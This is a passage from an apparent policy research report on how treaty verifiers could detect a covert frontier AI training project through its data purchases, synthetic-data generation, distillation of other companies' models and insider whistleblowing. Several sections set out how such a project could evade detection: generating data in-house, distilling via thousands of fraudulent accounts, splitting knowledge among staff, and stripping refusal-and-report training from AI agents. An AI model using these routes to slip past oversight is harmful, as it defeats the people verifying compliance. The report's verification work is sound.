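These firms draw on many thousands of people, most of whom work part-time. In October 2025 Mercor said it had more than 30,000 contractors, who earned about $85 an hour on average and more than $1.5 million a day in total. That daily total pays for about 17,600 hours of work, or about 2,200 people working eight hours each. Turing has advertised access to four million software engineers, though presumably only a small fraction work for it at any time.

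AI developers can also hire people instead of buying records. In the TechCrunch article *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says developers hire former employees of banks, consultancies and law firms because those firms do not want to supply data that would help a model do their work. The former employees can explain how they did that work.

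Contractors need instructions, and their employers do not always keep these secret. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale had left thousands of pages of project documents on Google Docs, where anyone with the link could read them. They included confidential material about work for Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI. A month later it reported on a similarly exposed Surge document, which listed the websites that contractors could and could not use when helping to train Anthropic's models. A covert buyer would try to keep its name out of the instructions, but they would still have to explain the task.

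The best cover story for these purchases is product testing. A company that serves existing models has good reason to pay experts to check their answers, and the same graded answers can train a new model. The amount of work may distinguish the two. Suppose that each task takes an expert ten hours at $85 an hour, and that a good test needs 2,000 tasks while a training programme needs 100,000:

2,000 × 10 × $85 = $1.7 million

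100,000 × 10 × $85 = $85 million

The task numbers are invented. A buyer testing a product can reuse the same test for many versions, while a developer training a model needs new tasks once the model has mastered the old ones, so large repeat orders are hard to explain as testing. Paying people to grade answers from a model that matches none of the buyer's declared ones would also be hard to explain, as would buying tasks far too difficult for those models.

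The other likely explanation for such orders is a permitted narrow model. A drug company could reasonably commission thousands of chemistry problems to train one. It would be much odder for the company to order training environments for chemistry, law, software engineering and AI research at the same time. Each vendor might see only part of that combination, so a verifier would need to compare orders across vendors.

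A treaty that stopped frontier development would make big orders stand out more. Mercor's customers other than foundation-model makers spent about $55 million in the first half of 2026, so one ordinary-looking company spending another $50 million there over six months would almost double the total. The treaty would also remove many of the innocent buyers, so a large order would be less likely to appear without a secret project and would be stronger evidence of one. Orders for advanced expert data would then be the strongest evidence that any of the three markets could provide.

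### Laws that require disclosure

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer a *general-purpose model* (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) on the European market to publish a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, developers report the approximate amount of data, the main public datasets and the most heavily crawled web domains. They also report whether they bought licences or used synthetic data, but they do not have to name the licence holders or state what they paid. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027.

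California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who offer generative AI to the public in the state. They must post a summary of their datasets that includes the sources or owners, whether they bought or licensed any of the data, and when they collected it.

A hidden model would fall outside both laws, because their duties begin when a developer offers a model to others. The AI Act does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market, and it exempts AI that serves only military, defence or national-security purposes. AB 2013 similarly exempts systems that a developer makes available only to a federal entity for such purposes. Neither law requires data sellers to report their customers.

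The summaries could still help a verifier check declared firms. If a company had bought a large set of medical problems but its published summaries didn't mention them, the verifier could ask what happened to them. The company might have used them for testing or abandoned the project, and neither law would require a public record of that. A treaty could close this gap by requiring data vendors to report large sales directly to the verifier, whatever the customer planned to do with the data.

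### Following the money

Wasil and colleagues proposed using financial intelligence to find hardware purchases, and the same methods could apply to data purchases. Banks record who paid whom, how much and when. They must also report suspicious transactions to a *financial intelligence unit*, a government office that analyses such reports. More than 170 countries and territories have units that share information through a network called the Egmont Group.

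A verifier with access to this system could start with a list of firms that sell expert data, licences or scanning services. She would look for payments to these firms from organisations with no declared need for what they sell, and identify the owners of any new company the payments passed through. She would then ask the vendor for the contract, because a bank usually cannot tell what a customer has bought. A $20 million payment to a data vendor could be for chemistry problems, product testing or ordinary recruitment.

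Banks would also need to know what to look for, because buying training data is legal and payments for it don't resemble fraud. In June 2022 FinCEN, the American financial intelligence unit, and the US Commerce Department sent banks a list of warning signs that a customer might be evading export controls on Russia. A similar list for AI could include a shell company that pays several data vendors, or a shipping firm that suddenly spends millions on expert-written mathematics problems.

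A project could avoid the vendors by hiring experts itself. Instead of a few large payments to companies, it would then make thousands of small payments to individuals, which might be harder for a bank to notice. But many more people would know that the organisation was paying them to write material for an AI model.

### States that do not need a market

All of this assumes that the project buys from someone outside its control. A government that takes data from its own firms and has its own employees write and grade tasks need not sign a commercial contract, and any payment could stay inside a classified budget. A foreign verifier would see none of this activity without an informant or access to the state's internal records.

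The largest states have many sources of training data and expertise. China's National Data Administration designated seven cities as centres for the data-labelling industry in 2024, and the United States is home to Mercor, Surge, Scale and Turing. China also gets data from abroad. In testimony to a US congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) says that China buys compiled data from vendors, intercepts data passing through its telecommunications infrastructure, and collects sensor data through its position in markets such as commercial drones. Of these methods, only buying involves a willing seller and a contract.

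This objection greatly weakens purchase records as evidence about the United States or China, the two countries most able to run a frontier project. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 15% of covert projects would place an order a verifier could find if they had to use a foreign market. Suppose also that only 2% would do so if their government could supply everything at home. If 0.5% of innocent organisations place such orders, the likelihood ratio falls from 30 to 4. Finding an order would then raise a verifier's suspicion from 1% to about 4%, instead of to 23%.

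A government with no large AI firms and few specialists could copy public text for free, but it would probably have to look abroad for advanced training environments and for experts in some of the fields it wanted to cover. The vendor, its bank and many of the contractors would then be in countries that could order them to hand over their records.

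## Synthetic data and copying from other models

A project can also get training text by having an AI model write it. The model can *rephrase* an existing document, rewriting it according to an instruction, or it can generate text from scratch, given little more than a topic. Rephrasing has become the more common method. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data company DatologyAI, names Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have used rephrasing heavily or gained from it.

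In rephrasing, the developer gives good documents, usually web pages, to a small model, each with a fixed instruction. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tests instructions to turn a page into a maths problem with a worked solution, a list of frequently asked questions, a table, or a step-by-step tutorial. A single page can yield several new documents, which the developer then mixes with ordinary web text.

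The new versions mostly repeat what the original said, but a model can learn more from them than from repeats of the original. In one of DatologyAI's tests, a model trained on web text plus summaries of the same text averaged 46.7% on 14 benchmarks, against 45.5% for one trained on the web text twice. The format may also help, since people mostly use finished models by talking to them, and DatologyAI estimated that under 3% of web text is conversational.

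### Trinity Large's eight trillion tokens

Synthetic data made up a large share of the corpus prepared for Arcee's Trinity Large. Sirovatka and colleagues report that DatologyAI, which prepared the corpus, generated over 8 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion were rephrased English web text, 1 trillion were in other languages, and 800 billion were computer code. DatologyAI combined these with 12 trillion tokens of selected web text to form a 20-trillion-token corpus, from which Arcee drew its training data. According to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*, the aim was to condense web text, not to make Trinity imitate a larger model.

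DatologyAI used ordinary software for the work. vLLM ran the rewriting model, Ray divided the documents among machines, and Kubernetes managed the machines, which could contain different types of chip. DatologyAI says its clusters peaked at 2,048 H100s.

### The cost of generating text

Suppose that each chip writes 10,000 tokens a second. Then 8 trillion tokens take:

8 trillion ÷ 10,000 = 800 million chip-seconds ≈ 222,000 chip-hours

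222,000 ÷ 720 hours ≈ 310 chips for a month

This speed is realistic for a small model. Niklaus and colleagues generated FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens, at about 9,200 tokens a second per H100. They also found large differences between its cost and that of earlier synthetic datasets.

| Dataset | Model that wrote it | Tokens per H100-hour | H100s needed to write 8 trillion tokens in a month |
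|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) | 33 million | About 340 |
| SYNTH | A specially trained model | 20 million | About 560 |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | Under 2.5 million | Over 4,400 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 1.1 million | About 10,000 |

A project would have little reason to use a large model for rephrasing. Niklaus and colleagues found that using a model with more than about 1 billion parameters didn't improve results for most instructions, though a complicated multi-step instruction worked best with 4 billion. DatologyAI found that the gains from larger models leveled off beyond 3 billion.

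The Decoder reports that Arcee trained Trinity's base model on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for 33 days, at a cost of roughly $20 million. That is about 1.6 million chip-hours. The 222,000 chip-hours for generation are 14% of this, and a smaller share of the computing power, because an H100 is slower than a B300. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per H100, generation would cost about $440,000.

DatologyAI may have used considerably more compute. Its 2,048 chips could have written 8 trillion tokens in five days at FinePhrase's speed, so it either used them briefly or ran slower models. If it kept all of them busy for a month, it used about 1.5 million chip-hours, nearly as many as the training run.

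A covert project could manage either amount of computing. The company in the earlier example, with 10,000 chips to spare, could generate 8 trillion tokens in less than a day at the assumed speed, or in a month with a model as slow as REWIRE's.

### Why synthetic text still needs human text

Niklaus and colleagues also tested whether synthetic text could replace web text completely. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged each model's scores over 12 benchmarks. A model trained on filtered web text from DCLM scored 13.77.

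| Format of the synthetic text | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Maths problems were the only format that did better than DCLM without web text. Mixing in web text improved every format, mainly on tests of everyday reasoning and language. Niklaus and colleagues also varied the synthetic share between 10% and 90%. Every mixture beat DCLM, and the best results came at 60% to 80%.

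These shares suggest how far a stockpile might stretch. If a project has 5 trillion tokens of distinct web text and makes 60% of its corpus synthetic, it ends up with 12.5 trillion tokens. At 80% it would have 25 trillion:

5 trillion ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 12.5 trillion

5 trillion ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 25 trillion

The second corpus would be larger than all but two in the earlier table of published token counts. But the experiments behind these shares used about a thousandth as many tokens, and the fourth or fifth rewriting of a page may be less useful than the first.

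Rewriting text seems to work better than repeating it. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) compares the two for models with 400 million and 1.1 billion parameters and finds that training on synthetic text based on a small stock of human text makes much better use of that stock than repeated passes over it. The advantage remained after later training on instructions and answers. A covert project with a fixed stockpile could therefore probably reduce the loss that Chai and Xiong measured for repeated tokens, though it would need some extra computing.

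Text that a model writes without a source document is less useful. Niklaus and colleagues found that a model trained on Cosmopedia, a dataset of this kind, scored 10.33, well below the 13.77 for DCLM. But in DatologyAI's experiments, adding Cosmopedia to web text raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 56.6% to 58.6%. That web text was barely filtered, so it was easier to improve on. DatologyAI's own rephrased data raised the figure to 63.7%, though the company sells this service and so has an interest in the result.

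One reason for the weakness is that the model writing the data can only draw on what it has already learned, including its mistakes. If developers keep training new models on the output of earlier ones, rare facts and unusual phrasing can disappear, a problem researchers call *model collapse*. Even a model that works from source documents can produce monotonous text. Of 10,000 maths problems that Qwen 3 wrote for Niklaus and colleagues, 7,619 began with the same heading. SmolLM2 followed its instructions less reliably, and only 68% of a sample of its problems had complete solutions, but training on its more varied text produced better models.

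DatologyAI tested whether a model could make up for missing training text by continuing documents. A small model trained on 20 billion tokens of web text averaged 46.2%. When trained twice on half that text, it averaged 45.5%. Replacing the second pass with another model's continuations of the documents brought the average back to 46.2%. The continuations probably contained some knowledge that the model writing them had learned from its own training data, which was far larger than 20 billion tokens, so the recovery isn't good evidence that the model created new information.

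*K2-V2* describes a cautious approach that kept natural text as the base of pretraining and used a 7-billion-parameter model to write question-and-answer pairs from existing documents. These pairs came to about 950 billion words, or roughly a tenth of the corpus. Trinity's synthetic share was about four times as large, which shows that a developer can train a capable model with that much synthetic text. Arcee did not train a version with less synthetic text for comparison, so it is unknown how that would have changed the model.

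Synthetic data reduces how much text a covert project has to find, but the project still needs a few trillion tokens of human text, which it can copy from public archives.

### What generation leaves behind

A project that generates text on its own machines contacts no website, data seller or bank. Arcee worked with a data seller, DatologyAI, and a seller like that could reveal a secret project. But Niklaus and colleagues have published their instructions, their software and the FinePhrase dataset, so a competent team could do without a seller.

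Generating text is also inference, so a company whose cover story was serving a model would be telling the truth about what those chips were doing. The software would look normal too, since companies commonly use vLLM to run chatbots. Inspectors who only had to distinguish training from inference would find no violation until the training run began.

They could still ask where the output went. A chatbot service sends its text to customers, while a project generating training data keeps it. If a company generated 10 trillion tokens in a month and its customers received 2 trillion, the other 8 trillion would need an explanation.

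A larger declared service would make this gap harder to notice. According to NVIDIA, a preview version of Trinity Large processed 3.37 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in its first two months. Eight trillion unexplained tokens in one month would be nearly five times that rate. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that Tencent's most popular model handled 14.7 trillion tokens in a week on the same marketplace. A service of that size would process 8 trillion tokens in about four days, and a verifier without exact records could easily miss the extra. OpenRouter's counts normally include users' input, so they overstate how much the models wrote.

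The company must also store the text. At four bytes a token, 8 trillion tokens take up 32 terabytes, which fits on two large hard disks. A search for the disks would be hopeless without a tip, but an inspector with access to the company's storage might recognise the contents, because millions of web pages rewritten as maths problems do not resemble customers' conversations. The company could say that it was preparing data for a permitted small model. The amount of text would be the best argument against this, but smaller models can also use trillions of tokens, as JoyAI-LLM Flash did, so an innocent explanation would remain possible.

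### Copying through another company's service

Distillation can leave much better evidence. To copy from another company's model, a developer has to send it questions and save the answers, and that company can log every exchange.

Developers can copy from another company's model with so few questions that the company would not notice. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples for further training of an Alibaba model.

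In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic described much larger efforts, accusing three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train competing models without permission.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted, according to Anthropic | What linked the accounts to it |
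|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for other answers | Details of requests, which led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, data analysis, image understanding | Details of requests, which matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Details of requests and infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

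An average of under 700 exchanges per account would not stand out, but Anthropic noticed patterns across accounts. It saw large numbers of similar questions aimed at the same narrow skills and, in DeepSeek's case, synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Some of the developers' requests had come through resellers that mixed them with other customers' traffic. Other AI companies that had seen the same activity helped confirm who was responsible.

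Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during this period, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A verifier would want this sort of early warning, which here came from a company monitoring its own service for commercial reasons.

The exchanges were valuable more for their content than their volume. If each produced 2,000 tokens, an assumed figure, 16 million exchanges would yield 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.1% of the text that DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on, but about 70% of the 45 billion tokens in Olmo 3's entire post-training set. Claude also graded answers, which human experts could otherwise have done. Distillation could therefore replace some of the purchases from expert-data firms that a covert project would find hardest to explain. The evidence could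 then be in an AI provider's logs instead of those firms' records.

Those logs would reveal less about a secret project than they did about Moonshot or MiniMax. Anthropic was able to match its evidence to employees' public profiles and a published product plan, and a covert project would try to avoid having either. Anthropic's account also covers only the campaigns it found.

### The dispute over distillation

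In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made broader accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said distillation was the core of the companies' strategy.

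The agencies advised American providers to look for accounts that use far more than their subscriptions should cover or that reach maximum use as soon as they open. They also wanted model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see, and suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected accounts. A verifier could use the account checks and the comparisons between companies with little change if the companies agreed to report to her.

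China replied the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry did not deny that Chinese firms distil American models. It called distillation a common and neutral technique and said American firms have distilled many Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had made a similar argument to American officials in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific.

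Chen and Li, writing in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, object that the advisory contained no evidence. The advisory lists models and skills in detail, but it omits the logs an outsider would need to check them, and some of its dates are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. These models include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions of V3, but then the stated period is wrong.

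Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The token counts cannot settle this, because a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a lot in post-training.

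Both governments accept that distillation is legitimate and common, and Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. So evidence of distillation alone would give a verifier little reason to suspect a covert project. Thousands of fraudulent accounts would be more suspicious, but ordinary competitors also have a motive to open them, and all three developers that Anthropic accused sell or publish their models openly. The evidence would be stronger if it led to an organisation that had declared no AI development.

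A project would leave no logs with anyone else if it distilled its own model, or if it downloaded a strong open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and queried it on its own machines. Answers collected from the open-weight model would look like any other unexplained output.

Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that developers who rely on it too heavily will depend on other people's breakthroughs. A project that only wanted to catch up might accept these limits, but one that wanted to beat the best existing models would eventually need tasks and solutions that those models could not supply.

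## The people who build the dataset and what they can infer

A project that copies public text, rewrites it on its own machines and distils its own model may leave no record with anyone outside, but the people who do this work would know what they had done. Whether that helps a verifier depends on how many of them understand what the data is for and whether any would tell her.

### What each job gives away

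Crawl engineers decide which websites to visit and how often, and they keep the downloads running. People who build search engines and web archives do the same work, so an engineer could spend months on a covert project believing that she was building an index. The instructions about what to collect might make her doubt it, since a search engine has no target share for, say, drone footage. When Nvidia was gathering video for a new model in 2024, a project email told staff to concentrate the following week on footage such as drone shots and nature, to match a "desired distribution" (quoted in Willison, 2024, *5th August 2024*).

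Extraction and filtering engineers turn raw pages into clean text. Most of this work looks innocent because search companies also remove spam, menus and duplicates. Deleting questions that appear in AI benchmarks is harder to explain. An archive or a search engine should keep a page of exam questions, and only someone who plans to test a model trained on the data has a reason to remove it. Developers of permitted small models also delete these questions, though, so an engineer can infer from this step that her employer is training a model, but not how large the model is.

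The researchers who choose the mixture learn much more. They compare small models trained on different blends of text, as was done for Olmo 3. Nvidia reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that adding a collection of synthetic legal text to a smaller model's pretraining raised its average on a legal benchmark from 64.6 to 74.7. Nobody judges a library or a search index by training models on it. These researchers also need to know the size of the planned model, because it affects how often they can usefully repeat text. They can multiply parameters by tokens to roughly estimate the computing power, which the draft treaty limits.

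Buyers and lawyers learn what the data is for when a contract has to state it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Tom Turvey emailed publishers in spring 2024 to ask about licensing books "for training AI". Anthropic's later bulk orders of printed books didn't require this explanation, because a buyer doesn't need the publisher's permission to own a printed book. A lawyer who drafts a licence will therefore usually learn what the material is for, but a colleague who orders second-hand books can go on believing they are for the research library.

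Synthetic-data engineers use the same software as a chatbot company, which might also generate text to test its products. The engineers' instructions to the model reveal more, because turning trillions of tokens of web pages into maths problems has hardly any use except training a model.

Managers of outside experts commission problems and check the answers, as they would for product testing. They usually have to see how well the model does to keep the problems hard enough for training. If it solves problems that all of the company's declared models fail, they can conclude that another model exists.

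### What the size of a corpus proves

Suppose that a filtering engineer knows only that her team's corpus holds 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves room for a model with this many active parameters:

10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 20 trillion) ≈ 8.3 billion

The size of her corpus doesn't prove a breach, because a company could train a model of that size on all of it with the verifier's approval. But almost any useful model trained on the whole corpus would need that approval. The treaty lets developers skip approval only below 10²² FLOP, which for a corpus this large allows about 83 million active parameters, far too few for a good chatbot.

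The engineer would therefore learn a lot if she could see whether her employer had an approved run. Baker and colleagues propose something close to this, letting employees confidentially view some of what their employer has told the verifier. If her employer had declared only inference, the engineer would then know that the declaration did not match her work. She might still be wrong to suspect a secret run, because the company could be preparing the corpus for sale or for a run it had not yet submitted for approval.

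### How many people do this work

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that AI companies named for three well-known models from 2023 and 2024. Some newer technical reports list contributors by task. Two from Nvidia, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), have separate lists for data work. The table adds some smaller efforts for comparison.

| Model or dataset | People named | What the list covers |
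|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 287 | Whole model, excluding Microsoft staff |
| Llama 3 | 529 | Whole model |
| Gemini | 1,254 | Whole model |
| Nemotron 3 | 68 | Pretraining data |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | At least 52 | Data generation and selection |
| Olmo 3 | 67 | Whole model |
| Trinity Large | 66 | Whole model, including 30 people at the data supplier |
| FineWeb | 8 | Authors of the paper on the dataset |

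Only eight people appear on both of Nvidia's data lists, so the company credited about 112 different people with data work on these closely related models. Four of the 68 people who worked on Nemotron 3's pretraining data are also credited for its architecture, so some data staff knew the model's design as well as its training data.

These lists are a loose guide to how many people a project needs. Companies define "contributor" differently, and Baker and colleagues note that the lists probably leave out people such as suppliers' staff and the workers who build data centres. The lists may also overstate the number a covert project needs, because a company that publishes its work has no reason to limit whom it credits, while a covert project would want to involve as few people as possible.

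The smaller efforts are probably a better guide to that minimum. Sirovatka and colleagues name 27 technical staff and three leaders at DatologyAI, which prepared all of Trinity Large's pretraining data and may have had other customers at the time. Arcee therefore needed few data specialists of its own, but 30 people outside the company knew what it was training. Hugging Face's FineWeb paper has eight authors, and nine people are credited with olmOCR, the tool that Ettinger and colleagues used to read Olmo 3's academic PDFs. FineWeb and olmOCR are now free to download, so a covert project could use them without hiring anyone who built them.

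### What coding agents change

Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that automation could reduce the number of people involved in AI development and make whistleblowing less effective. As of late 2026, coding agents can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Much data work consists of such tasks, including writing a filter, repairing an extraction tool or launching a set of small training runs. An agent could also start from the code that Ettinger and colleagues published for Olmo 3.

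Contributor lists from large companies do not yet show a smaller workforce. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) names more than 90 people whose first names fall alphabetically between Ritika and Tim, which suggests a total of several hundred. This is weak evidence about a project trying to stay small.

A reasonable guess is that five to ten people with good agents could now assemble a bulk corpus from public sources, compared with the 30 who prepared Trinity's. Agents would replace fewer of the people who negotiate with sellers, manage outside experts or decide which skills the model should have. The data team for a general frontier model would need more people for each skill for which agents could not prepare the data alone.

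Each member of a smaller team also knows more. Someone who supervises agents at every step from the crawl to the mixture sees the whole pipeline, while each of 68 specialists might see only part of it. Automation therefore leaves a verifier with fewer possible informants, but each could reveal more.

AI agents working on a secret project might report it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A secret project could use a model without this training or remove the training, but whoever did so would then know that something was wrong.

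### Three cases that came out

Data work at Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta has become public through insiders or internal messages, most quickly in Nvidia's case. 404 Media's *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping ‘A Human Lifetime’ of Videos Per Day*, published in August 2024, drew on internal emails, documents and Slack messages, and on an anonymous former employee. Nvidia was downloading videos from YouTube, Netflix and elsewhere to train a model for a project called Cosmos. PetaPixel's *Nvidia Used Videos From Netflix and YouTube to Build AI Model* (2024) reports that staff had compiled over 38.5 million video links.

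Nvidia staff knew what the videos were for. According to Dupré's *Nvidia Caught Stealing Mind-Boggling Quantity of YouTube Videos to Train AI*, vice-president Ming-Yu Liu wrote in May 2024 of building a "video data factory" that would yield a human lifetime of training data per day. When an employee raised concerns about the project, Liu replied that it was "an executive decision" and that the company had "umbrella approval for all of the data". Dupré adds that Nvidia had tried to hide the downloading from YouTube. Nvidia said that it complied fully with copyright law. In January 2025 it announced Cosmos and said the models were trained on 20 million hours of video (Fortune, 2025).

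The leak came about three months after Liu's email and five months before the product. That would be useful warning of a finished model, but it might come too late to catch the data gathering. An 80-year life is about 700,000 hours, so a factory that met Liu's target of one lifetime of video per day would produce 20 million hours in about a month.

OpenAI's case took longer. In April 2024 a New York Times investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, described how an OpenAI team had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4. The model had been on sale for about a year by then. Three people with knowledge of the matter said that employees had discussed whether this broke YouTube's rules, and two said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had helped to collect the videos. At 9,000 spoken words an hour, the transcripts would come to:

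1 million × 9,000 = 9 billion words ≈ 12 billion tokens

That is less than 0.04% of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on. The number of people who know about a source depends little on how much text it supplies. A source that is awkward to obtain can create more witnesses than a huge public archive that anyone may copy.

Mora reports in *New Meta Emails Reveal That the Company Downloaded 81.7 TB* that a Meta employee refused in October 2022 to help download pirated books. Meta's managers had also discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Publishers Weekly reports that the talks stalled in spring 2023 and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg then approved the use of unlicensed material. In April 2023 a researcher wrote that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". Torrenting means downloading through a network whose users also pass files to one another. TechSpot puts the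 total downloaded at 81.7 terabytes or more.

Some of this reached the press early because the Times had obtained recordings of 2023 meetings in which Meta staff discussed collecting copyrighted material despite the risk of lawsuits. The written messages became public only on 5 February 2025, 28 months after the first refusal, when a court unsealed them in a case that authors had brought against Meta (Konnath, 2025, *Meta AI Used 'Astonishing' Load Of Pirated Works, Writers Say*). The authors also requested support tickets and cloud-storage bills going back to January 2022, according to an August 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025).

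In all three cases the staff knew they were collecting training data, because their employers openly trained AI models. They disagreed about whether the sources were legal. The cases are good evidence that data work leaks when employees know its purpose and some of them object to it. We can infer little from them about workers whose employer lied to them about the purpose. The cases also come from companies that journalists and copyright owners were watching, and they exclude projects that nobody exposed.

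### Whether someone who suspects will speak

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what leads people to report wrongdoing. They randomly selected 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers and used interviews and news coverage to record dozens of details about each. The cases span 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020.

At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 90% knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The second figure is discouraging for a verifier, because people who knew only part of what was happening hardly appear in the sample. Either they stayed silent or nobody acted on what they said. Beri and Baker cannot tell which, since they studied only tips that succeeded. Harry Markopolos, one of the few outsiders in the sample, worked out from Bernard Madoff's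 investment returns that they were fraudulent. He first wrote to American regulators in 2000, but they never stopped the scheme, which collapsed in 2008.

At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. A report that takes a year would come too late to stop an eleven-day training run, but it could still expose a project that spent years collecting data. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, as the Nvidia employee's did, while at least 83% of the last reports went to someone outside. An employee of a covert project who first asked her manager would therefore alert the project before the verifier heard from her.

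Moral concern played some part in at least 87% of the cases, but at least 43% of the whistleblowers had feared retaliation and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers did suffer retaliation. Someone who only suspects a breach faces the same risks and may also be wrong.

Beri and Baker recommend that an office for AI whistleblowers offer anonymity, protection and a share of any fine. They also suggest an advice service to help people judge whether they have reasonable grounds for a report. This may be the most useful proposal for data workers, because if a crawl engineer, a filtering engineer and a book buyer from one company each described a small oddity to the same office, its staff could infer more than any of the three could alone.

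The office would need many people to do this. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 whistleblowers. An AI office would also hear from worried staff at companies whose models were within the rules.

### Divided knowledge and state secrecy

A project can reduce the risk by letting fewer people understand it or by making each of them less likely to talk. Suppose that everyone who understands the project has the same small chance p of telling the verifier in a given year, and that they decide independently. With n such people, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

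1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to three of the team sizes above, with invented values for p.

| People who understand the project | If each has a 1% chance of telling | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 50% | 7% |
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 8 | 8% | 0.8% |

A small team of carefully chosen people would have both advantages. Its risk would be closer to the table's bottom right corner than to the top left, and the two corners differ by a factor of more than sixty. In practice people don't decide independently whether to speak. One resignation may encourage others to speak, and members of a loyal group may keep each other quiet.

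Giving each worker only part of the information reduces n but makes the data worse, because engineers filter better when they learn how a model did on their last attempt. During midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues had people test individual sources with quick experiments, then tested the combinations centrally. A project could copy this arrangement and hide the final model from the people testing single sources, but they would still see test scores and know that someone was training a model. If it hid the scores too, they could not tell whether their changes helped. The researchers who choose the mixture would need all the information either way, so dividing the work can hide a project from many of its workers but not from the few who would have the strongest evidence.

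State secrecy lowers p because a government can vet its staff, watch them and imprison anyone who talks. These measures don't always work. Of Beri and Baker's cases, 43% involved government bodies, and intelligence was the most common field, with 20% of the total. Three cases concerned the US National Security Agency. But 73% of the cases took place in the United States, which has a free press and many organisations that support whistleblowers, so the sample provides little evidence about countries without them. Even in the United States, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner were identified and imprisoned after leaking government secrets anonymously.

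Moral motives may also work differently in a state project. An employee who believes rival states are cheating might see silence as her duty. Another might think the project endangers everyone, including her own country, and an agreement would give her a rule to cite and somebody to tell.

Baker and colleagues propose that verifiers regularly meet employees in person, which would make it harder for a government to stop employees from reporting. These meetings require the government's cooperation and would leave out staff at undeclared sites. To learn what those staff know, the verifier would have to rely on intelligence services, which can recruit a source or intercept messages without the government's permission, or on people who had left the country. Beri and Baker suggest offering such people the S visa, which the United States grants to foreign informants.

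A government that has to hire experts abroad to write training tasks cannot vet them as thoroughly as its own officials or easily punish them for talking. These experts would know less than the researchers who choose the mix of training data, but they could approach a verifier at much less risk.

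## Testing cover stories against all the evidence together

A heavy crawl, an unusual order or an engineer's unease is weak evidence on its own. A verifier can learn more by asking which traces a project would leave together, and whether one cover story explains them all. The traces depend on what the project already has.

### What three projects would still have to gather

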